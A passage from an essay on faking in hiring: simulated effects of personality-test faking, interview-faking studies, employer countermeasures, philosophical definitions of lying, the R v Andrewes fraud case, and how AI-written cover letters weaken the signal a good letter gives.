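Across all 1,000 applicants, faked and honest scores have a very high correlation of 0.90, so the test still measures conscientiousness in the pool as a whole. But it is least trustworthy for the applicants the employer is choosing between. About 72 percent of those right at the cutoff are fakers, and the fakers who get jobs score 2.40 on average, when their honest average would be 1.40.

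So far, we have assumed that fakers do the job as well as honest applicants with the same honest score. The next table shows the results without that assumption, with performance measured in standard deviations above the average honest applicant.

| Fakers' performance compared with equally conscientious honest applicants | Correlation if all are honest | Correlation if 40% fake | Hires' performance if all are honest | Hires' performance if 40% fake |
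|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 better | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 worse | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

If fakers are 0.2 standard deviations better at the job, faking raises the correlation and the employer gains. The break-even point is an advantage of about 0.12 standard deviations. But in every row, fakers take 80 percent of the jobs and an honest applicant has a 3 percent chance of being hired, so a higher correlation is not evidence that honest applicants got a fair chance.

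The result also depends heavily on other assumptions. If all 1,000 applicants added the same amount to their scores, their order wouldn't change and the employer would hire the same people. If there were 500 jobs instead of 100, fakers would take 58 percent of them, and an honest applicant's chance would fall from 50 to 35 percent, a much smaller proportional loss than with 100 jobs. The example also assumes that the employer hires on this score alone, which few employers do.

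The most important assumption may be that faking is unrelated to honest scores. Tett and Simonet point out that people with low honest scores have the most room to fake, but this doesn't necessarily make hiring worse. If only the 400 lowest scorers faked, and each added one standard deviation to their score, none would reach even the original cutoff, and no honest applicant would lose a job. Fakers displace honest applicants if the fakers were already fairly strong candidates, or if they were weak candidates who faked a great deal.

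The faking in the example raises the average score by 0.4 standard deviations, which is realistic. ITB's *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?*, an overview of recent research, reports that Hu and Connelly found rises of 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness among real applicants. Nobody knows how much each applicant contributes to that rise, so the example's 40 percent is a guess.

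### Does the correlation fall in practice?

*Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) is a discussion among five former editors of the field's two main journals. One of them, Michael Campion, who also co-wrote the interview studies described earlier, had found 18 studies of whether faking affects the correlation between test scores and job performance. Eight found an effect and ten did not.

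John Hollenbeck, another of the editors, doubted even the eight. He suspected some of them reported a difference between two groups because a correlation was statistically significant in one and not in the other. That is a mistake, because the correlations may be almost identical. With 84 people, for example, a correlation of .22 is significant at the usual level and one of .21 is not. He also thought most applicants inflate their scores by roughly the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

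The studies that found no effect are also weak evidence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the example's fall from 0.25 to 0.22, a researcher comparing two separate groups would need about 21,000 people in each. Most studies of faking are far smaller, so they would usually miss an effect of that size.

In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues pooled many studies to compare correlations from settings where little depended on the test, such as assessments of current employees, with correlations from applicants. In studies that did not match the two settings, the average was .17 when little was at stake and .13 for applicants. In studies that did match them, the averages were .27 and .12. Tett is a co-author of this analysis, and he and Simonet had earlier cited a similar result from four samples,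 in which the average was .28 for employees and .08 for applicants who were later hired.

Loy and colleagues conclude that faking substantially reduces the validity of personality tests. The matched result is worrying for anyone who relies on these tests, but faking may not explain all of it. In the example above, a fall from .27 to .12 would require fakers to perform about half a standard deviation worse than equally conscientious honest applicants. That is possible, but the settings also differ in other ways. For instance, employees often take the test around the time their managers rate them, while applicants take it months or years before anyone can rate their work.

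Another problem is that researchers usually have performance data only for the applicants who were accepted. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025), which avoided this problem, used samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people from two large financial institutions. The same assessment predicted the same outcome about equally well for applicants and for people already with the institution, although the applicants had clearly managed their impressions. But the study describes these people as consumers, so they were probably customers rather than job applicants. The study shows that impression management doesn't always damage prediction, but provides little evidence of how often it damages hiring.

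Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) reviewed the recent research in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* and concluded that faking lowers validity but the tests keep some useful predictive power. This seems right if "useful" is taken modestly, because personality tests don't predict performance very well to begin with. In Campion's summary of earlier meta-analyses, the median correlation was .10, or .18 after statistical corrections, compared with .20 and .40 for tests of cognitive ability. Kevin Murphy, a third editor, thought this low validity was a far bigger problem than faking.

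### Is faking a useful skill?

Some psychologists think faking may even help an employer choose well. In socioanalytic theory, a person's identity is how she wants others to see her, and her reputation is how they actually see her. It takes social skill to turn one into the other. If Joan can come across as dependable on a questionnaire, she can probably come across as dependable to her colleagues, and on this view the test is meant to predict her reputation at work.

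Self-presentation theory, which Marcus (2009) developed from similar ideas, describes the skills involved in more detail. An applicant has to work out what the employer wants and then present herself that way. Researchers call the first skill the ability to identify criteria, and they measure it by asking people what they think each question in a test or interview is meant to assess. Tett and Simonet reject the theory but fairly report the evidence for it. People who are good at identifying criteria tend to perform better at work, even when researchers take cognitive ability into account. Tett and Simonet also cite a 2015 study by Ingold and colleagues in which people who faked more on a personality test got higher performance ratings from their supervisors.

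Several of the editors in Morgeson and colleagues' discussion had a similar intuition. Hollenbeck pointed out that Disney employees have to look like they're having a good day every day, and wondered how someone who couldn't fake a personality item would manage it. Murphy noted that one definition of faking is saying what you think you should say instead of what you want to say, and said we already call this "civilization." He was more worried about applicants who know what answer is expected and can't or won't give it.

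Tett and Simonet's main reply is that a conscientiousness test that rewards social skill lacks construct validity, however well it predicts performance. The test may also give the employer information it already has, since faking well takes cognitive ability and many employers test for that separately. They argue that if the job needs social skill, the employer should use a test designed to measure it.

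They also question the evidence that fakers perform well. Researchers often measure performance by asking supervisors, and someone who is good at impressing employers may also be good at impressing supervisors. She could work hard only when the boss is watching, or explain away her failures skillfully. In that case faking does predict higher ratings, but partly because the ratings reflect more impression management. This is a serious problem for Ingold and colleagues' result. It is less of a problem in jobs such as sales, where impressing people is much of the work, but even there the findings conflict. Tett and Simonet cite one study in which faking was associated with better sales performance and another, of retail sales, in which impression management made no difference.

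Some evidence also suggests that fakers behave worse. Tett and Simonet cite a 2011 study by Peterson and colleagues in which people who faked more on a conscientiousness scale also did more things that harm an employer. Tett and Simonet's own example is that a willing faker might pretend to be ill to play golf. The link makes sense, because someone who deceives an employer to get a job may well do it again afterwards. But the evidence on overall performance is too mixed to say which row of the table is closest to the truth, and the answer probably varies by job.

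They also argue that any benefit from faking wouldn't last, because faking distinguishes between applicants only while some of them answer honestly. If applicants learn that employers don't mind, nearly all of them will fake, and they will differ only in how well they do it. I think this is right about incentives, but it overstates the damage. If everyone faked by about the same amount, applicants would rank in the same order as if they had all answered honestly, as they do in the example. The result is bad only if people differ a lot in how well they fake and that skill has little to do with the job.

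None of this helps the honest applicants who lose their places. Hollenbeck accepted that even small changes in rank order make fakers more likely to get the job, though he thought any single decision based on such a weak test was unreliable anyway. Campion, who took the problem more seriously, described a client whose test gave 5 percent of applicants perfect scores, which he thought very few people could earn honestly. The client was so selective that this group was displacing an equal number of more honest people, and it cared more about that than about the correlation. Campion also saw an ethical problem in using tests that are easy to fake. Tett and Simonet add that an employer that asks for honest answers while secretly welcoming faking is penalizing the applicants who answer honestly.

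The argument from social skill applies much better to personality tests than to factual claims. An employee who can act cheerful on a questionnaire can use the same ability with customers. But if Joan claims advanced SQL skills she doesn't have, her social skill won't help her write the queries. The argument also assumes that she worked out for herself what the employer wanted to hear, and an AI assistant that writes her application can do that for her.

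### Do interviewers reward faking?

At the end of the semester, Levashina and Campion asked the 85 students who had reported their faking in one real interview whether that interview had led to another or to a job offer. About half said it had. The researchers controlled for the students' grades, gender and number of previous interviews, and for the interview round.

Students who used extensive image creation, the kind of faking closest to lying, were more likely to succeed. A student in a first-round interview who had had two interviews and did none of it had an estimated 31 percent chance of a good outcome. For a similar student who did it "to a little extent", the chance was 77 percent. Image protection, such as hiding the reason for leaving a job, seemed to lower the chance to 11 percent, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Embellishing and flattery made no clear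 difference.

The jump from 31 to 77 percent is a very rough estimate. Even if the 31 percent is exactly right, the data are compatible with anything from about 48 to 93 percent for the second student. "To a little extent" is also more faking than it sounds, because it is an average over all the items for constructing, inventing and borrowing, and most students scored below it. The study can't show that the lies caused the success, since students who are confident enough to make up a story may do better in interviews for other reasons. Levashina and Campion advise caution about the exact probabilities and say they don't want students to conclude that they need to fake.

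An experiment can separate faking from confidence by interviewing the same people twice. In *Tell me sweet little lies*, Buehl, Melchers and colleagues did this with 111 psychology students in Germany, using a structured interview meant to predict success at university. For one interview, the students dressed formally, met a faculty member in a conference room and imagined applying for an attractive master's program. The top 5 percent would win 50 euros. For the other, they wore everyday clothes and talked in a department kitchen to a master's student, who asked them to answer as truthfully as possible. Half did the formal interview first.

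The average score rose from 3.20 out of 5 in the honest interview to 3.62 in the formal one, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. Students with higher cognitive ability tended to improve more, as did those who were better at working out what the questions were assessing, but both correlations were weak (.18 and .16).

The scores also predicted different things. The formal interview better predicted grades (.34, compared with .15 for the honest interview) and fellow students' ratings of academic performance (.24, compared with .01). The honest interview predicted citizenship behavior, which means helping others and supporting the university beyond what it requires, much better (.51, compared with .13). Employers might therefore have different reasons to worry about faking, depending on whether they want someone to do difficult work alone or a generous colleague.

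These results support self-presentation theory up to a point. The difference for grades was only just significant, and it fell just short of significance once the researchers allowed for differences in how the two interviewers behaved. More importantly, the researchers told students in the formal interview to put their best foot forward, rather than to lie. The students admitted to more faking there, but they may also have prepared better examples and concentrated harder, as good students do in exams. We can't tell how much of the .34 came from faking and how much from effort. The .51 has a weakness too, because the students rated their own citizenship. Someone who thinks of herself as helpful will say so on the questionnaire and again in an honest interview, whether or not her classmates would agree.

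Studies that ask people about both faking and work give less favorable results. According to *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, a paper on preventing interview faking, Henle and colleagues found that people who faked more in interviews reported worse job performance and much more misconduct at work. All of this was self-reported, so it may partly reflect how willing people are to admit to things. Ingold and colleagues found no significant relationship between interview faking and supervisors' ratings of performance.

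### What employers can do

Employers can't realistically rely on catching fakers in the interview. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites a study in which interviewers spotted between 12 and 19 percent of faking tactics. Researchers have done better by transcribing answers and scoring them for features such as logical structure and detail, but even this method was right at most 63 percent of the time. An employer who rejected people based on these scores would turn away many honest applicants.

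Employers may reduce faking a little by asking about past behavior instead of imaginary situations and by skipping follow-up questions. In Levashina and Campion's practice interviews, average faking was lowest with past-behavior questions and no follow-ups (1.41 on the five-point scale) and highest with imaginary situations and follow-ups (1.98), though the type of question hardly affected the faking closest to lying. A later survey of recent applicants by Bourdage and colleagues found less faking in interviews that included questions about imaginary situations. But the survey didn't assign people to interviews at random, so Levashina and Campion's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

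The finding that follow-ups increased faking may not apply to every kind of follow-up. The interviewers used stock prompts such as "Why?" and "Please explain in more detail", which invite a longer answer without testing it. If Joan says she rescued a corrupted database, an interviewer could ask which tables were affected and who else was working that weekend. Levashina and Campion did not test questions like these, and they suggest looking for follow-ups that clarify an answer without encouraging faking.

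Warnings about faking have worked better on personality tests than in interviews. ITB reports that a 2025 meta-analysis by Moon and colleagues found warnings reduced faking on personality tests by 0.31 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. For interviews, *Thou Shalt not Lie!* describes three experiments. Two asked people how they would behave in an imagined interview, and the third used a simulated one. The researchers tried warning applicants that lies would be detected by an analysis of what they said, or by an algorithm that analyzed their expressions or voice. For face-to-face interviews, they tried more objective questions and a friendlier interviewer. None of these reduced faking or the intention to fake, and in the imagined interviews the warnings made applicants view the process less favorably. An earlier experiment by Law and colleagues found less faking after a warning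 that some questions measured honesty, so warnings may occasionally work, but they are unreliable.

As ITB notes, an employer that warns applicants it will detect all faking is saying something false, and the warning may frighten honest but self-critical applicants more than confident liars. Robert Dipboye, another of the editors in Morgeson and colleagues' discussion, instead suggested telling applicants what a test measures and letting them explain their answers, in the hope that they would want to find out whether they fit the job. He admitted that this is a lot to ask of people who need work.

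A forced-choice test makes faking harder by asking applicants to choose between equally attractive statements, such as "I am a highly reliable team player" and "I am an effective problem-solver", so they can't claim every virtue at once. Hollenbeck and his colleagues tried this when selecting MBA students. They paired each statement about conscientiousness with one about another trait that people endorsed equally often. The average conscientiousness score fell by about half a standard deviation and the scores spread out more, as you would expect if there was less faking. The scores' correlation with grades hardly changed, and a journal rejected the study because the method had not "solved" the problem.

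The correlation was a poor test of success. In the worked example, eliminating faking would raise it only from 0.22 to 0.25 but would triple an honest applicant's chance of a job. A method can be worth using for its effect on who gets hired, even if the correlation doesn't change. ITB cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues that found people can still fake forced-choice tests, but generally less than ordinary ones. Dunlop and colleagues caution that many ways to prevent faking, including forced choice and more neutral wording, have practical or statistical drawbacks. They call for larger studies that follow the same real applicants across settings.

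Some editors proposed planting claims that can't be true, much as the Port Authority did with its imaginary connector. Neal Schmitt's example was a programming test with the statement "I program in Exit", a language he made up. An applicant who agrees with several such statements is probably lying, though Campion worried that some would just be careless. According to ITB, these items have had limited practical value.

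Employers can also reduce the damage by using the scores to reject the lowest scorers instead of picking the highest. ITB suggests that personality tests may be more useful for this. In the worked example, faking lowers an honest applicant's chance of getting through from 90 to about 85 percent if the employer rejects only the lowest 10 percent, but from 10 to 3 percent if it hires only the top tenth. Hollenbeck made the related point that a high score may be real or faked, but someone with a low score couldn't or wouldn't even pretend. An employer using the test this way would need some other method to choose among the applicants who passed.

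The most direct remedy for false factual claims is to check them. An employer can confirm certificates, use a short work sample to see whether Joan can write a database query, and find out from a former colleague who led the project. Threatening to check seems to do much less. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports an experiment in which Bill and colleagues told participants that people they named, such as former supervisors, would be asked to verify their answers, and that anyone who lied would be excluded. The warning hardly changed how much participants intended to fake, but it slightly increased their intention to emphasize qualifications they really had.

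## Is it still deception if employers expect some exaggeration?

Honest applicants lose jobs to people who fake, so an applicant who exaggerates may feel that she is only keeping up. She may also argue from convention that moderate exaggeration deceives nobody, because employers expect it. Suppose Joan is now competent at SQL, and every employer assumes that "advanced" on a résumé means competent and "competent" means beginner. Employers will judge her skill correctly if she writes "advanced", but they will underestimate her if she writes the literal truth.

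Employers seem to expect some exaggeration. Canadian HR Reporter's *The fine line between self-promotion and lying* advises them to accept that résumés generally include some "puffery". But an employer can expect exaggeration without knowing who is exaggerating or by how much, and the argument that expected exaggeration isn't deception depends on the employer knowing both.

### Business as poker

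The best-known defense of expected deception is "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (1968), by the economist and consultant Albert Carr. He used "bluffing" to cover conscious misstatements, exaggeration and the concealment of relevant facts. Carr thought that an executive who always told the whole truth would be at a heavy disadvantage, and he compared business to poker, where players deceive each other and nobody thinks less of them for it. In a passage that appears in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he based his argument on business having "the impersonal character of a game".

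College of Charleston's *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* outlines Carr's argument that people in business act correctly as long as they obey the law. So an applicant can't use his argument to defend an invented degree if inventing it is fraud.

John Paul Rollert, who teaches business ethics, criticizes the poker analogy in Chicago Booth's *Is Lying Part of Business?*. A poker player knows that he may bluff and that the casino will throw him out for hiding an ace up his sleeve, but business has no equally precise line between acceptable deception and cheating. Rollert also thinks Carr's moral argument comes down to the claim that everybody does it. The College of Charleston outline adds that people's livelihoods are at stake in business, that it isn't clear everyone has accepted the special rules, and that nobody can opt out. The last two objections are especially strong in hiring,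 because Joan needs a job and can't avoid the bluffing the way someone can stay away from a poker table.

Poker also differs from job applications because everyone who can lose money to a bluff is playing and knows the rules. When Joan exaggerates, the person who loses out may be another applicant who told the truth and came second. Even if the employer excuses Joan for misleading it, it can't excuse her on that applicant's behalf.

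A defender of Carr could give up the claim that everyone has agreed to the rules and argue instead that employers knowingly risk being misled. That is reasonable for an experienced recruiter who could have checked. It doesn't work for the other applicants, who can avoid the risk only by not applying.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

Whether an expected exaggeration is a lie depends partly on how you define lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition: to lie is to make a statement you believe is false, intending the other person to believe it.

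Misleading someone, in the narrow sense, means using a true statement to create a false belief. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Joan does the same if she writes "2023–2024" for her four-month project so that readers will think it lasted a full year.

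Withholding means leaving out the truth. Under most definitions it isn't lying, because the person makes no statement, but it can still deceive. Some philosophers define lying differently. Sissela Bok defines a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated", which would also cover Mary's answer.

On these definitions, the listener's expectations matter only if they affect what the speaker intends. Thomas Carson's definition gives expectations a larger role. He thinks a person lies only if she makes a false statement she doesn't believe and warrants its truth, meaning she promises or guarantees, at least implicitly, that it is true. Jennifer Saul similarly says that a speaker lies if she says something she believes is false while taking herself to be in a "warranting context", where statements come with that guarantee. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

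Carson's main example of a missing guarantee is bargaining. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (Carson, 1993), a homeowner tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price she will accept, though she would take $80,000. Standard definitions count this as a lie, but Carson argues that it typically isn't one. If two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits and each knows that the other does, neither is guaranteeing anything. But in *The Morality of Bluffing*, he objects that a critic credited him with an unqualified defense of bluffing, which he explicitly rejects.

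The same reasoning can apply when a job applicant, Joan, negotiates pay. If she says she couldn't accept less than $85,000, and both sides understand this as an opening position, she is doing what the homeowner did. Her résumé is more like the homeowner's description of the roof. It tells the employer what she would bring to the job, and the employer has little else to go on when deciding whom to interview. Many application forms make the guarantee explicit by asking applicants to sign a statement that the information is correct.

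The convention could also work as a kind of code. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if he believes the visitor will understand that she doesn't want to see him. Likewise, Joan isn't trying to deceive anyone if she writes "advanced" because she believes this employer will read it as "competent". But she has to believe this about the particular employer, and she has usually never met the person who will read her résumé. If she exaggerates to get ahead, she isn't using the code either, because she needs the reader to discount her claim by less than she has inflated it.

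General distrust of résumés isn't enough to turn exaggeration into a code. Carson rejects a rival definition of lying partly because it implies that a notorious liar can't lie to people when he knows they distrust him, although according to the encyclopedia, his own definition seems to have the same result. Whatever the right definition is, an employer that distrusts résumés in general can still end up with a false belief about Joan.

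### Why discounting doesn't protect honest applicants

Suppose we can score SQL skill in points, and 100 people apply for a job. Forty describe their skill accurately, 40 add one point, and 20 add three. The average inflation is

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 point.

The employer somehow knows this average and subtracts one point from every claim. Here is what happens to Joan and two of her rivals:

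| Applicant | True skill | Claimed skill | Employer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, who is honest | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Ken, who adds one point | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Lena, who adds three points | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The employer's estimates are right on average across the 100 applicants, but of these three, only Ken's is right. Lena is the worst of the three but ranks first, and Joan is the best but ties for last. Subtracting the same amount from everyone can't change their order, so an employer that only wants the top-ranked applicants would pick the same people if it believed every claim.

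A discount does make a difference when the employer compares applicants with a fixed standard. If the job requires 7 points, an employer that takes the claims literally will think all three applicants qualify. An employer that subtracts a point from each claim will think only Lena qualifies, when only Joan does.

Advising Joan to add one point, as Ken does, works if she alone does it, because the employer will then estimate her skill correctly. But if all 40 honest applicants follow this advice, the average inflation rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 points. Once employers notice and subtract 1.4, Joan is underrated again. If she and the other 79 moderate applicants then add 1.4 points, the average rises to 1.72. The average stops rising only when everyone adds three points, and then only if people like Lena don't start adding more. They probably would. In Knowledge at Wharton, a professor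 named Schweitzer observes that getting away with deception emboldens people.

If everyone added exactly three points, the argument from convention would be correct, because employers could subtract three and recover the truth. But employers would have the same information if nobody exaggerated. And anyone who hadn't learned the convention, such as a recent immigrant or the first person in a family to apply for an office job, would look three points worse than they are.

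An employer could try to discount each applicant separately. According to Express Employment Professionals' *Resume Embellishment on the Rise*, which reports a Harris poll, employers say they can spot exaggerations "a mile away". But interviewers seem to miss most faking, so this confidence is probably misplaced. An employer could also discount the highest claims more heavily, because exaggerators are more likely to make them. That would lower Lena's standing, but it would also hurt honest applicants who are exceptionally good.

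### Vague praise and definite claims

The argument that employers expect some exaggeration works best for phrases like "excellent communicator". So many applicants describe themselves this way that a sensible reader learns almost nothing from it. The phrase is also so vague that it is hard to say what would make it false. An applicant who communicates fairly well can therefore use it without misleading anyone.

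Dates, degrees and licenses are different because they are either true or false, so a reader can't correct for exaggeration by scaling them down. Suppose 100 applicants list a certificate and 10 of them never earned it. An employer that knows this but can't check might treat every certificate as 90 percent likely to be real. The 90 honest applicants then lose a tenth of the value of their certificates, and the other 10 get nine-tenths of the value of a certificate they don't have. The honest applicants can't make up the loss by exaggerating a little, because they already claim the full certificate.

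I think inflating a claim is deceptive when the claim is definite enough for a reader to rely on, even if the employer can't check it. "I led the database migration" is hard to verify, but it has a definite meaning, and it is false if someone else led it. The employer depends more on the applicant's word here than they would for a certificate.

Some claims are partly vague. "Advanced SQL" has no official standard, and two competent analysts might disagree about whether Joan qualifies. But if she can write only basic queries, no reasonable reader would call her advanced. One way to test a phrase is to imagine the interviewer asking what she meant by it. "Strong SQL" was fair if Joan can truthfully answer that she writes queries across several tables every week, but not if she would have to make up a project to defend it.

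### Employers mislead applicants too

A company might advertise a salary of $70,000 to $110,000 with no intention of paying more than $80,000, or call a team "fast-growing" a month after laying off a third of it. HRKatha, a publication about human resources in India, asks whether a hiring system "built on inflated expectations" can reasonably expect accuracy in return. A newsletter from Hidden Gem Career Coaching tells job seekers that they are not lying but "matching energy", and complains that companies give people modest titles to save on pay.

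Dees and Cramton (1991) give a more careful version of this defense in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*. They ground moral obligations in the trust that other people will follow the same rules, so an obligation weakens when there is no basis for that trust. Their main example is again deception about the terms a negotiator would accept. The argument fits the misleading pay range well, since Joan can fairly hide the lowest salary she would take if the company hides how much it would pay.

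Joan can correct for other kinds of employer dishonesty without saying anything false. An advertisement might ask for five years' experience with software that came out three years ago. She can apply anyway and say that she has used it for two years, because the company can't mean the requirement literally. If her title was "assistant" but she supervised two people, she can keep the title and describe the supervision underneath.

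None of this justifies claiming skills she doesn't have. It would harm people who had nothing to do with the advertisement, including the honest applicant she displaces and the colleagues left to do the work she can't. The New Social Worker makes a similar point about applicants who fabricate their backgrounds. Other people's dishonesty may make the system unfair, but the solution is to remove the incentive to lie.

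Joan also usually can't tell whether this particular employer is misleading her. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (Cramton and Dees, 1993) argues that much undesirable deception in negotiation is defensive. People suspect the other side will behave badly, so they do it first to protect themselves. The same could easily happen in hiring. Employers who expect exaggeration ask for more than they need, and applicants exaggerate when they see impossible requirements.

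### Facts that invite discrimination

Applicants have a much better defense when they leave out something that might lead to unfair treatment. A 58-year-old might omit her graduation year, a Muslim applicant might omit his volunteer work at a mosque, and a pregnant applicant might not mention her pregnancy. These facts don't tell the employer how well the person would do the job, and in many countries rejecting someone because of them would be illegal. An employer that doesn't know them may judge the applicant more accurately.

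This defense also holds up when we consider the other applicants. If the 58-year-old gets the job, a younger rival loses only the advantage the employer's prejudice would have given him, since the 58-year-old made no false claim about ability.

Applicants face a harder choice when an employer asks directly, because declining to answer a question about pregnancy may give the answer away. The philosopher Hugo Grotius held that a falsehood is a lie only if it violates the listener's right to judge freely. Kant thought that if a thief grabs someone by the throat and demands to know where he keeps his money, the victim can say he has none without lying, because the thief has no right to demand the truth. Bok objects that definitions like these are too narrow, and it does seem more natural to say that the victim tells a justified lie. German labor courts have reached a similar result in practice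 by allowing applicants to give a false answer to an impermissible question about pregnancy.

The defense covers only facts that the employer has no legitimate reason to use. It doesn't cover a suspended license or a dismissal for stealing from the last employer. A criminal record is a harder case, because its relevance depends on the offense, how long ago it was, and the job.

A good reason for hiding one fact doesn't justify inventing another. Someone who spent 2022 being treated for cancer can leave out the reason for the gap, but she can't fill it with a consulting business that never existed. Listing dates by year instead of by month to make the gap less visible is defensible if it hides only the illness. If it also makes a four-month project look like a year of experience, she misleads the employer about something it is entitled to know.

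### Dating profiles and admissions essays

Readers of dating profiles expect some exaggeration too, and researchers have measured it without relying on confessions. For *The Truth about Lying in Online Dating Profiles*, Hancock, Toma and Ellison compared 80 online daters' profiles with their actual height, weight and age. According to NextShark's *There's Something Most Online-Dating Profiles Have* (2016), 81 percent had lied about at least one of the three, most often weight and least often age. The lies were usually small. About 53 percent of the men had lied about their height, so a woman who takes an inch off every man's stated height will be unfair to the men who didn't lie, much as the employer in the example is unfair to Joan.

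For *Profile as promise* (2011), Ellison, Hancock and Toma interviewed 37 online daters about what counts as misrepresentation. They propose treating a profile as a promise that the person who turns up will not differ fundamentally from the one described. This view helps explain why someone might forgive a date for being five pounds heavier than his profile says, but not for being married. It also allows a dater to describe himself as he expects to be by the time he meets someone.

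Some claims in a job application can work like this, such as Joan's claim that she finishes what she starts. But if she claims a degree she doesn't have, intending to live up to the claim won't make it true. A dater who lies about his height also has to meet the person he lied to, which probably helps keep the lies small. An employer, though, may not discover for months that Joan can't write a complicated query, and by then the other applicants have gone elsewhere.

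University admissions essays come with different expectations. Readers know that applicants choose a flattering story and that teachers often help with the draft, so a polished essay needn't deceive anyone, but they do expect the story to have happened to the applicant. In 2007 UCAS, the British university admissions service, used software to look for copying in about 50,000 personal statements. More than 200 of them told the same story about burning a hole in a pair of pajamas at the age of eight. In the terms used for interviews, nearly all of these applicants were borrowing, though one of them may really have burned his pajamas. The software could find only copied stories, so the study didn't measure how many applicants made up original ones.

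### What counts as fraud

In England, lying on a job application can be fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006. A person commits this offense by dishonestly making a statement that she knows is or might be "untrue or misleading", intending to gain by it or to cause someone else a loss. A literally true statement can therefore count if it is misleading. Because the offense requires dishonesty, a person is unlikely to go to prison for calling himself an excellent communicator.

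The claims in the UK Supreme Court case *R v Andrewes* (Hodge and Burrows, 2022) were much more serious. In 2004, Jon Andrewes applied to be chief executive of a hospice in Taunton, a job that required a degree and ten years of management experience. He claimed two degrees from Bristol, an MBA from Edinburgh and a diploma in accounting, but had none of them. He also claimed to have been chief executive of a charity since 1998, but the records showed a year's employment at a related trust and no sign that he had run it. He signed the application form to confirm that everything in it was correct.

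The hospice interviewed two people and hired Andrewes at £75,000 a year. He stayed for over ten years, and his annual reviews rated him strong or outstanding. In 2006 he told the staff he had finished a PhD, which was also untrue, and insisted they call him Dr. Andrewes. He used similar lies to get paid positions at two National Health Service trusts. When the truth came out, he pleaded guilty to one count of obtaining a pecuniary advantage by deception, under the law in force in 2004, and two counts of fraud. The judge, who sentenced him to two years in prison, was willing to assume that Andrewes had worked hard and done well, but said his dishonesty had denied other people the positions.

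Andrewes' good work did affect how much money he had to give up. He had earned £643,602.91 after tax. The Court of Appeal had ruled that he should lose none of it, since his employers had received good value for his salary, while the prosecution argued that he should in principle lose all of it. The UK Supreme Court chose a "middle way" and held that he should lose the difference between what he earned through fraud and what he would have earned without it, which it put at £244,568.

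That figure is 38 percent of his total earnings, and his starting salary at the hospice was 38 percent higher than the £54,361 he had earned before. If the court calculated it from that increase, the figure looks too high, because a 38 percent rise on the old salary is only 27.5 percent of the new one. Using 27.5 percent would reduce the figure to about £177,000. Any error made no practical difference, because Andrewes had only £96,737.24 available and the court ordered him to pay that.

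The court would have treated a regulated profession differently. If a surgeon operates without the required qualifications, the work itself is illegal, and confiscating everything she earned would not be disproportionate. Drystone Chambers' *Sentence*, a summary of the case for lawyers, explains that such work has no value that the law should recognize. By this reasoning, it wouldn't matter whether her operations had gone well.

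Joan is very unlikely to face prosecution for writing "advanced SQL", but she could lose her job. Canadian HR Reporter recommends that application forms warn applicants that the employer may dismiss them for knowingly misrepresenting their education or experience. An applicant who has signed such a form can hardly claim later that she thought nobody would rely on her answers.

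## What changes when AI writes the application?

Joan could lose her job for falsely claiming "advanced SQL." But if an AI assistant writes her cover letter, an employer may learn less about her even if every word is true. A good letter used to show that the applicant was able and willing to write one, but an assistant can now produce one for anybody in seconds.

### Why a good letter carries information

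Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. In Michael Spence's theory of signaling, an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others.

Suppose a freelance job pays $400, and a letter tailored to the advertisement raises an applicant's chance of getting it by 5 percentage points. The letter is then worth $20. Joan understands the advertisement and can write the letter in 15 minutes. If her time is worth $40 an hour, the letter costs her $10. Lena knows less about databases and has to look up half the terms, so the same letter takes her an hour and costs her $40. So Joan writes the letter, and Lena sends a generic one. The employer can infer that Joan is probably the better analyst, even if her letter doesn't mention any qualifications.

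Now an assistant writes the letter in one minute, which costs either applicant about 67 cents. Both will send one, so the employer can't tell them apart by their letters. Once employers notice this, a tailored letter stops raising anyone's chances.

Nobody in this example has faked anything. Lena's letter may describe her skills accurately, and she never said she wrote it unaided. If it says she spent a weekend studying the company's database and she didn't, that is an invention, whether she or an assistant wrote it. An assistant might add such a claim without being asked, but letters would lose value as signals even if assistants never did this.

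Good writing can also help simply because the reader understands it. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, call this the "clarity view" and contrast it with the "signaling view", in which employers treat good writing as a sign of ability. Writing help is good for both applicants and employers under the clarity view, but under the signaling view it should lead employers to hire worse workers.

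### A trial of help with spelling and grammar

Van Inwegen and her co-authors tested this in a randomized trial with 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in June and July 2021. For half of them, a writing tool underlined mistakes in the profile that served as their résumé and suggested corrections. About 195,000 people wrote a profile that the platform approved. Among them, 3.3 percent of those with the tool found work within a month, compared with 3.1 percent of those without it. That is an increase of about 8 percent, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 percent.

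People with the tool didn't apply for more jobs or ask for more money, so the difference probably came from how employers reacted to their profiles. Employers seemed equally happy with the people they hired from both groups, giving each group an average private rating of 8.84 out of 10, which supports the clarity view.

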